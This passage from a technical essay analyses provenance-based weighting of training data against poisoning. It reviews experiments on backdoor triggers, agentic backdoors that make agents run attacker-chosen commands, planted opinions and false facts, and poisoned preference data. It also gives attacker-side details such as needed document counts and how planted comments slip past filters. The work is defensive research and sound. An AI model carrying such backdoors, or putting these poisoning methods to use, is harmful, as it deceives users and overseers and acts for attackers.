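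where $W_y$ is the total weight of the items that give answer $y$. Let $W$ be the total weight of all the items and let $p(y) = W_y/W$. Then

$$L = W\left[H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which the model can't change. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when

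$$q(y) = \frac{W_y}{W}$$

The model reproduces the weighted frequencies of the answers. With all 205 items at full weight, B's share is 202/205, or 98.5%. With only the attested sources, B's share is 2/5, or 40%.

An occupancy cap lies between these. If the unattested pages together may hold at most a tenth of the attested weight, their total is 0.5, and B gets 2.5/5.5, or 45.5%. More generally, if a share $s$ of the attested weight supports B and the cap is a fraction $\kappa$ of the attested weight, then

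$$q(B) \le \frac{s + \kappa}{1 + \kappa}$$

When $\kappa = 0.1$, the pages can add at most about 9 percentage points to any answer, however many there are. That can still reverse a close dispute, because the pages make B the favourite once its attested share exceeds 45%.

### Four forms of the rule

The following table applies four versions of the rule to the flood example. The last column shows what happens to a claim that no attested source covers if the rule is applied to all unattested pages, as a developer who can't check a whole corpus for contradictions might do. Strictly applied, the proposal discounts a page only for contradicting an attested source, so every version would leave such a claim at full weight and the most common answer would win.

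| Form | Probability of B, 200 pages | Probability of B, 20,000 pages | No attested source covers the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 40% | 40% | The model learns nothing about it |
| Multiplicative weight of 0.01 | 57.1% | 98.5% | The most common answer prevails, with less training behind it |
| Occupancy cap of one tenth | 45.5% | 45.5% | The cap is zero, so the pages drop out |
| Provenance label, no weight | 40% if the question carries the "attested" label | 40% if the question carries the "attested" label | The most common answer probably prevails |

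Exclusion gives unattested pages a weight of zero. An attacker gains nothing by adding pages about a claim that attested sources cover, so they have a reason to target claims those sources don't cover. Exclusion also discards the counts that 200 residents made themselves.

A multiplicative weight only increases the number of pages an attacker needs. At a weight of 0.01, B draws level with A at 100 pages, because A leads by one attested source and each page counts for a hundredth of one. An attacker with 20,000 pages has the same effect as one with 200 pages and no weighting rule. In *ANML*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) propose multiplying four scores, which rate an item's consistency with other data, its verification, its contributor's reputation and its age. In their example, a well-verified source scores 0.8 for both verification and reputation, and a poor one scores 0.1 and 0.15. If the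 other scores are equal, 43 poor items outweigh one good item, and an attacker with a text generator can easily produce that many. Zahn and colleagues also warn that multiplying unreliable scores amplifies their errors, and they offer other ways to combine the scores.

Under an occupancy cap, extra pages stop helping B once the cap is full, but they can still crowd out other unattested pages. If 20 honest pages supporting A share the cap with the attacker's 200, the honest pages hold one eleventh of the available weight, and the attacker can reduce that share further by publishing more. A cap on its own is also easy to fill. In the flood example, one page at full weight would fill the cap of 0.5. Also weighting each page at 0.01 would raise that to 50 pages and leave the upper limit unchanged.

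A provenance label leaves every page at full weight and adds a marker that shows whether its source is attested. The loss then splits into one part for each label, and the model that minimises it learns a separate frequency for each. B has a probability of 40% given the "attested" label and 100% given the "unattested" label. In theory, extra unattested pages can't affect the attested answer, but the same parameters produce both answers, so in a real model they may still do so. The developer also has to attach the "attested" label to questions when people use the model, because otherwise the answer may drift towards the overall frequency of 98.5%. If no attested source covers the claim, the training data never pairs that question with the "attested" label, and the model will probably fall back on the answer in the unattested pages. The label has to come from checks outside the page's text.

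### Why a cap needs a floor

A cap defined as a fraction of the attested weight is zero when that weight is zero. If a developer applied the cap to every claim, a village dialect described only on amateur websites would disappear from training.

A lone attested source can also outweigh many correct unattested ones. Suppose 200 independent, unattested local pages describe a custom correctly and one attested encyclopedia describes it wrongly. If the local pages' combined weight is capped at one tenth of the encyclopedia's, the wrong version gets 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the probability. An attacker who could obtain a single certificate would look for subjects that no other attested source covers.

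A floor is a minimum total weight that the unattested pages may hold whatever the attested sources contain. *Solidago* (2022), which describes a system for combining many people's scores of the same items, has this structure. It limits the excess voting power of insufficiently trusted users to a fixed amount plus a fraction of the trusted voting power. Applied to training, with $T$ for the attested weight, the limit on the unattested weight would be

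$$U \le \phi + \kappa T$$

With a floor $\phi$ of 1, the weight of one ordinary source, the mistaken encyclopedia's share falls from 91% to 48%. The amateur pages about the dialect, which no attested source covers, can keep a combined weight of 1.

The floor also gives weight to attackers. In the flood example, a floor of 1 raises the limit to 1.5 and the probability of B to 54%, so the pages reverse the answer. Any floor above 0.5 would reverse it. A developer could instead set the limit to the larger of $\phi$ and $\kappa T$, rather than their sum, so that the floor has no effect where attested sources are plentiful. A floor of 1 would then produce a tie in the flood example.

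A weight floor doesn't protect claims that only unattested sources cover. It keeps the subject in the training data, but each page still gets an equal share of the weight, so an attacker's 200 pages outweigh ten honest ones.

### What fails to carry over to large neural networks

The derivation of weighted frequencies assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss and that the model can set its answer to each question freely. The robustness theorems assume more. For example, the bounds of Charikar and colleagues require convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so they don't apply to training a network from start to finish.

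Discrepancy also stops being informative when a model can memorise. A very large network usually has some setting that answers every item from one source correctly and every item from another wrongly, as long as the items differ. The discrepancy between the two sources is then close to its maximum, even if both are honest. Konstantinov and colleagues exclude this case by assuming uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, every available model performs about as well on the sample as on the distribution behind it. Large networks may well generalise in practice, but this theorem doesn't explain why or guarantee that they will under attack.

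Most of these guarantees also concern average error, while a poisoner may care about one fact. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, studied an opponent who knows which question the learner will face and can alter a fraction $\eta$ of the training items. When even the best available model makes some errors, the extra error that the opponent can force is, apart from logarithmic factors,

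$$\min\left\{\sqrt{d\eta},\,1\right\}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of yes-or-no questions that the models can answer in every possible combination. The proof uses $d$ coins with separate biases. An opponent who wants to mislead the learner about one coin can use every allowed alteration on that coin's tosses. With 1,000 coins, altering 0.01% of all tosses is enough to alter about 10% of that coin's tosses.

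The flood concerns only one claim among a great many. Its 200 pages are a fraction $\eta = 2 \times 10^{-8}$ of a corpus of 10 billion, but even that small a fraction makes the guarantee vacuous if a model can store $d = 50$ million unrelated yes-or-no facts, because then $d\eta = 1$. This is consistent with experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents worked on models of different sizes. A developer therefore has to limit the unattested share of the data on each claim, because a limit on the share of the whole corpus would let all 200 pages through.

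*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues more broadly from such limits that large models cannot be both accurate and secure, especially when their data comes from very different users. The accuracy achievable under poisoning gets worse as the model grows and as the data becomes more varied. This is a worst-case argument, and a particular attacker may do far less damage. But the variety it identifies as a weakness includes the honest disagreement that the proposal is meant to preserve.

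The weights may also lose their effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influenced deep networks early in training but mattered less with each pass over the data, as long as the network could fit every example. Once a network classifies an example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss on that example whatever its weight. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same for image classification.

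Direct contradictions should be less vulnerable to this. If two pages lead up to the death toll with identical words, no model can give both A and B a probability of 100%, so the weights still determine how it divides probability between them. In the 2025 experiments, a linear model trained on data it couldn't separate kept favouring the answer with the higher weight. But if 200 pages lead up to B with different words, a network can memorise each context separately, and over many passes it might learn B from all of them despite their low weights.

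A developer can avoid that risk by applying the weights through sampling. Instead of training on all 200 pages with a weight of 0.0025 each, the pipeline would sample once before training begins, including each page with a probability of 0.0025. The expected total weight is still 0.5, but most runs would include none of the pages, so the model couldn't memorise them.

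## Poisoning experiments on language models

In the worst case, 200 pages in a corpus of 10 billion could decide one answer, but a real model may respond differently. Researchers have tested how models respond by planting text in their training data and measuring what changes.

Some of these experiments plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Others plant a claim that no particular source disputes. A few try to overturn a claim that good sources support. Only these last experiments test the proposed rule directly, because it discounts a page for contradicting an attested source.

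### Hidden triggers

A model has a backdoor if it misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need more documents to poison them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document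 began as ordinary text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

After training on 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish in response to the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already indicates noticeably damaged text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

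The pattern held in two other tests. In one, a trigger switched a model with 6.9 billion parameters from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

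Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more complex behaviour. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained an ordinary-looking trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters,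 it did so on 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

However, 0.1% of that corpus was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after the later training stages. But their result suggests that 250 documents may be far too few for harder behaviours.

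The number of poisoned documents needed to lower a model's overall quality also may not be near-constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats that as a separate question and studies how quality falls as the poisoned share of the data rises.

The proposal, strictly applied, would not discount any of these documents, because no attested source contradicts them. A developer would have to discount all unattested text to weaken a backdoor, including the pages about village dialects that the rule is meant to protect.

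### Claims that nobody in particular disputes

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted opinions instead of triggers. Their texts favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and gave reasons such as comfort or safety. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with the planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The experiment added no text opposing the planted view, though ordinary web text may contain opinions on both sides.

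Clean models favoured the attacker's choice in 52% to 55% of comparisons, close to chance. The model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured it in 63.7% of comparisons at the lowest dose and about 71% at the two higher doses.

These results also suggest that the amount of planted text matters more than its share. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means more planted text for a larger model. The following table converts the shares into approximate token counts for two of the models.

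| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards the planted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

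Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, although the larger model trained on 11 times as much text overall. The other model sizes fit this pattern less closely.

Unlike the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, the planted opinions faded when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

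### Claims that good sources support

In the flood example, the model is trained on the 200 pages alongside sources that give the other figure. Three studies of contested claims varied the proportions of true and false text.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained existing models on statements about 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. The models had between 500 million and 7 billion parameters, and the share of false statements ranged from 10% to 100%.

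In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) kept the number of true statements fixed at 465 for each of 11 capital cities and added 500 or 1,000 false ones to the training data. They repeated this with different cities and false answers, and tested models with 500 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

The table combines their results with those that Krestnikov obtained for one consistent false rule.

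| False share of the statements | Study | How often the false answer won |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Churina and colleagues | 5–9% |
| 50% | Churina and colleagues | 27–33% |
| 52% | Tian and Rizoiu | 55% |
| 60% | Krestnikov | 72% |
| 68% | Tian and Rizoiu | 100% |
| 80% | Krestnikov | 90% |
| 90% or 100% | Churina and colleagues | over 55% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. Churina and colleagues let the models answer freely, and typically a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither option, so fewer could match the false one. The other two studies compared the probabilities of a true and a false answer, so every result counted as one or the other.

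In all three studies, models became more likely to give the false answer as its share grew. Five hundred false statements about a capital did not reliably override 465 true ones. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, 250 documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text. The likely reason is that the clean text did not involve the trigger, whereas each true statement about a capital makes the model less likely to give the false one.

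This favours an occupancy cap over a fixed weight. A cap of one tenth of the attested weight would hold the unattested share to about 9%, close to the mildest dose in Churina and colleagues' experiment. The support is indirect because the true statements in that experiment all agreed with each other. None of the three studies tested whether an attacker could tip the balance when good sources disagree, as in the flood example.

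None of these experiments planted a fixed number of false documents and then greatly increased the number of true ones, which would show whether the near-constant count of poisoned documents also holds for contested claims. The doses were also high. At 500 and 1,000 false statements per capital, false text made up about 21% and 35% of Tian and Rizoiu's training tokens.

Inconsistent errors are less effective than a single repeated error, even when they outnumber the truth. When Krestnikov gave each problem two different random errors, the correct solution received 45% of the probability, compared with the 33% expected from its share of the training data. With four errors, it received 36%, compared with an expected 20%. An attacker therefore does better to repeat one wrong death toll than to invent several.

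### Effects beyond the direct answer

These experiments mostly judge a model by asking it about the planted claim. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the model's answer predicts how it uses the fact. They used a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contains a country's capital, and a fixed rule uses the answers to choose one of eight cards.

Across eight models, heavy training on false statements made the false capital win 96% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the game ended on the false card in only 3% to 21% of rounds. For some facts that passed the direct test, the game still ended on the false card more often than it did after truthful training. Testing a model with simple questions can therefore overstate the damage or miss it.

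Their second test used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. When passages based on the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, the models claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected passages and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure 183. Others reported 13 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the claims.

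Later correction did not always repair the damage. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on data in which false statements about capitals replaced the true ones, then trained them on the truth. The corrected models again preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still scored 82.7%. If this holds more widely, keeping attested sources in the data limits the harm even when some false text gets through.

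Medical misinformation is a case where the wording of a full answer matters. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues used blinded clinical review to judge the harm in model-generated passages, as Tian and Rizoiu note.

### What a tenfold discount would do

Suppose a developer gives every unattested document a weight of 0.1. If only the total weight matters, 250 poisoned documents would count as 25, well below the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment. The attacker would need between 1,000 and 2,500 documents to get the same effect.

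That is a hypothesis. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that reduced the amount of planted text tenfold, and their results vary widely:

- In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.01% barely changed the shift, from 19.0 to 18.7 points.
- In their smallest model, the same cut halved the shift.
- In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the same cut reduced the rare string's success from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts, with one training run at each dose.

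Lowering a source's weight may therefore achieve almost nothing if the attacker has planted far more text than the attack needs, and a great deal if the attack is only just strong enough to work. All these experiments removed documents, whereas the proposal would keep them and give them less weight.

Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples worked less well when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples behind a single update to the model. They suggest that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data for the attack to work. If so, 2,500 poisoned documents at a tenth of the weight could do more than 250 at full weight, because they take part in more updates. Cutting the weight to a tenth would then raise the number of documents needed by less than tenfold.

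Applying the discount through sampling avoids this uncertainty, because the attacker then needs ten times as many documents, on average, to get the same number included at full weight.

But an attacker who needs ten times as many documents need not spend ten times as much. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and estimated that about 0.13% of the pages the attacker tries would reach the final training set with the planted text. Getting 250 documents in would take roughly 190,000 attempts, and a tenfold discount would raise that to 1.9 million. They consider up to a million attempts feasible with automated posting, so the discount might make this attack harder but still feasible.

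Because the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, collecting ten times as much web text doesn't protect a developer, and may give the attacker more places to publish. For the largest model in the gibberish experiment, limiting unattested text to 1% of the corpus would still admit about 6,000 times as much text as the attack needed.

A direct test would be to train matched models on the same planted documents, giving those documents a different weight in each model. For contested claims, the test would also vary the number of attested documents that contradict the planted ones.

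### Preference labels and user feedback

An attacker can also target the stages after pretraining, where the datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues review several earlier attacks on these stages. Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 poisoned examples in instruction tuning to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human preference data used to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. A trigger phrase then made the final model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Fu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of attacks on preference learning and found that the attacks worked.

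According to Souly and colleagues, none of these studies examined how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and many report only the percentage of data that was poisoned. It is therefore unclear whether a near-constant number of false preference labels would be enough for an attack to succeed, as a near-constant number of poisoned examples was in fine-tuning.

The answer matters most for user feedback, where one person with many accounts can rate the same kind of answer again and again. The proposed rule would discount those ratings only where they contradict attested raters, so the developer would need some attested ratings on the same subjects. (Attackers can also poison the stored memory that an agent consults while in use, which requires no training at all.)

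### Text that passes the filters

Developers already remove a great deal of web text because of its content, and some filters detect outliers, items that differ from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in 2018 that attackers can evade such defences. These filters can only remove items that score as unusual on a particular measure, so an attacker who knows roughly what that measure is can write items that look normal.

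Filters for language model training data have the same weakness. Graf and colleagues simulated planting short comments on real web pages and passed the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. They score whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words has little effect on the score. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

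Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a simulation of this step, the rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural text but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting is therefore least effective against plausible false statements in ordinary prose, the kind of poison the proposal is mainly meant to address.

Hu and colleagues found that plain prose documents describing the unwanted behaviour worked far better than sample conversations demonstrating it. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the documents succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. The conversations would also have been easier to catch, because they follow recognisable templates.

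Provenance doesn't depend on how a text reads, so better writing alone would not help an attacker. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, but did not test this. Their attack also shows why this could be difficult, since a newspaper may sign its articles and still publish readers' comments below them. If the pipeline treats the whole page as attested, the attacker's comment gets the newspaper's full weight. The developer therefore has to separate the comments from the article before assigning weights.

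## Experiments on how models settle conflicts between sources

Provenance weighting would matter less if models already favoured the better source when two sources disagree. Researchers have tested for this tendency by putting contradictory documents in a model's prompt, and by training a model on such documents and later questioning it without them. A prompt does not change a model's parameters, so the prompt experiments are only indirect evidence about what a model would learn from training on the same documents.

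### Contradictory documents in a prompt

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They built 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables in each pair described the same fictional person, building or other subject but differed in one detail, such as nationality. Both versions were plausible, and because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't know the answer from training.

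Each table could carry the name of an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private person. Schuster and colleagues measured how much the names changed the answer. If A is the answer in one table, the source preference is

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

For example, if a model gives A a probability of 50% without source names and 60% with them, its preference for A's source over the other is 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because the order also affects the answer.

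Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

This resembles a crude form of the proposed rule, but the models could judge sources only by their names, which an attacker can fake. A developer also can't rely on asking a model which sources it finds credible. Schuster and colleagues compared the preferences that models stated with those they showed when answering. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly favoured one source when stating its preference and the other when answering.

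The proposal is meant to keep honest disagreement visible, but most of these models chose one answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% for tables without sources, even though the prompt gave no basis for choosing between the answers.

Newer models also tend to overlook disagreement when they write full answers. *ConflictScore* tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 contentious questions, with retrieved documents that contradicted each other. With an ordinary prompt, some documents supported and others contradicted 51% to 54% of the claims in the models' answers. A claim that acknowledged both views would usually not have been counted as contradicted, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it. Prompts that asked for more balance changed the percentage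 of conflicting claims by less than two percentage points, and one of them made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

### Repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then paired one government table with a conflicting social media claim and varied how that claim appeared. The table below shows the average change in source preference compared with a prompt that gave each claim once, from one source.

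| How the social media claim appeared | Average change | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |

All 13 models favoured the social media claim when its table appeared twice. Most of the change came from the repeated text, and a second user's name made a difference of only a few points. By the probability argument, a second independent witness should count for much more than a second copy of the same testimony. Most models even favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table that had a source.

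Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The experiment tested only one repetition, so it doesn't show what effect 200 repetitions would have. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning step by step, so newer models may do better.

### A fine-tuning remedy

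Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models they tested. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student". The teacher saw each table once. The student saw the same prompt, sometimes with one table repeated, and learned to give the teacher's answer either way. The loss was

$$L = 0.2\,D\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f_t(C_U)\,\|\,f_s(C_R)\big)$$

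where $C_U$ is the prompt without repetition, $C_R$ is the prompt with it, and $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the answer probabilities of the teacher and the student. $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term preserves the model's original source preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used government agencies and social media users, neither of which the student had seen in training. In the final test, the researchers also told the model to consider credibility.

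- Between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The preference for government also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.
- Between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

The researchers acknowledge that deleting the duplicate table would have worked just as well in such a simple setting. They also don't know whether the method would work on realistic documents, where people reword what they repeat. The student learns the teacher's ranking of sources, sensible or not. The method corrects how a model reads a prompt and wasn't designed to stop it from learning a false death toll from 200 pages in its training data.

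### Contradictory documents in training

A model has less information for settling conflicts in training than in these prompts. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that pretraining text comes from many sources without labels, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by their style. A model also rarely sees two documents on the same subject together, so to detect a contradiction it has to compare a document with what it has already learned.

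Li and colleagues found that models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and favoured its claims over conflicting ones in less polished text. The preference was clearer in larger models. It may offer some protection against careless mistakes, but not against an attacker who uses a text generator to produce polished text.

Generated variations may also teach a claim effectively. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in which adding paraphrases to the training data raised a model's memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. The experiment didn't test contradictory claims, and other studies have reached different conclusions about the benefits of paraphrasing. But if the result applies to contested claims, 200 rewritten versions of a paragraph would teach the false death toll much better than one page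 would, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't remove any of them.

### Why consistent errors are harder to reject

In Krestnikov's experiments, models modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but generally did not prefer them to a consistent false rule. The original explanation was compression. A model can store one rule and apply it to every problem, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. If training favours explanations that take less space, correct mathematics has an advantage over random errors but not over an equally compact false rule.

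Krestnikov tested this with false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If the compression account were right, the correct solution would have done better against the longer rules. Instead, its share of the probability was 55.6% against the shortest rule and between 51% and 53% against the others. The revised paper therefore withdraws the claim and treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

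Another experiment suggests that models give the correct answer less probability when the wrong answers are predictable. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When the training data used one at random, the correct answer received 54% to 57% of the probability in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the models could learn the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. This may mean that the models moved towards the false pattern or only that they became less confident in the correct answer. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer used in training. It had 65% of their combined probability in the model for which Krestnikov reports this comparison in detail.

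These experiments also show that a common test, comparing the correct answer with just one wrong answer, can exaggerate a model's preference for the truth. If a model has seen many different errors, it spreads probability among them, so the correct answer easily beats any one of them. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution won 87.4% of these comparisons but received only 59.0% of the total probability.

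Models also failed to reject consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, "France" always became "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance.

When sources conflict, a model may find it even harder to learn the correct death toll of a flood than the correct solution to a math problem. Correct solutions follow shared rules, so learning one problem can help with another, but no general rule determines a death toll. A model may have little besides frequency and style to help it choose between two figures.

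### Where the conflict sits inside a model

A model trained on two conflicting figures may retain both. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined this in four models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. They further trained each model on invented biographies of 2,000 people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on only one version of each biography.

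A language model processes text in layers, and the researchers estimated what it would have predicted after each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain until layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions continued to become more certain, while the other became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict in their last few layers.

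Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer by intervening in attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. Their most reliable method, amplifying the 30 heads that contributed most to the desired answer, changed the answer in 84% to 99% of the invented conflicts but only 48% to 78% of conflicts about real subjects. They also looked for a set of heads that would work for conflicts in general, but intervening in the heads that appeared most often across conflicts worked much less well, particularly for real subjects.

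The researchers concluded that separate parts of the network probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. If so, a provenance label might help by strengthening the signal from an attested source, but this experiment didn't vary the sources. It also examined only attention heads. The researchers created the conflicts by further training existing models, and these may differ from conflicts that arise in pretraining.

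### Learning which labels to rely on

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a label can change how much a model learns from a statement. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions linking each alias to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random six-character string.

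1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag always contradicted them. If a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, for instance, the answers described xyz as a queen.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage indicated which definitions to use.
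3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, without including any tags in the questions.

The model answered questions about aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second. The main experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the difference was small but consistent across 20 runs.

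This result is more promising for provenance than the scheme that applies the "attested" label to users' questions, because the tags appeared only in the training data yet still affected answers to unlabelled questions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the result as an inference in which the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that accounts for the pattern of agreement in its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation. They think it unlikely that the model looked up a definition's tag when it answered questions, because they could not recover the tags from its internal activity at that point. If the tag acts mainly during training, relabelling an attested source that is later found to be dishonest may not fix the problem unless the developer also retrains the model.

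Several other results affect how a developer could use such labels:

- The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, but weakened when each training update used more examples. It practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset, although the model's general performance also fell.
- When the tags were right for 95% of people, the tag mattered more than the facts. The model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true ones with the unreliable tag. An attested source with a good record could therefore be an effective way to plant a lie.
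- A tag that the model had never seen before sometimes worked better than the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag won when they combined the two training stages. A developer shouldn't assume that a model will discount an unfamiliar label.

Each second-stage alias had only one definition, so the experiment didn't set two labelled sources against each other on the same claim, let alone five against 200. The data was also artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues called for tests on the kind of data real language models train on.

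### Web addresses as labels

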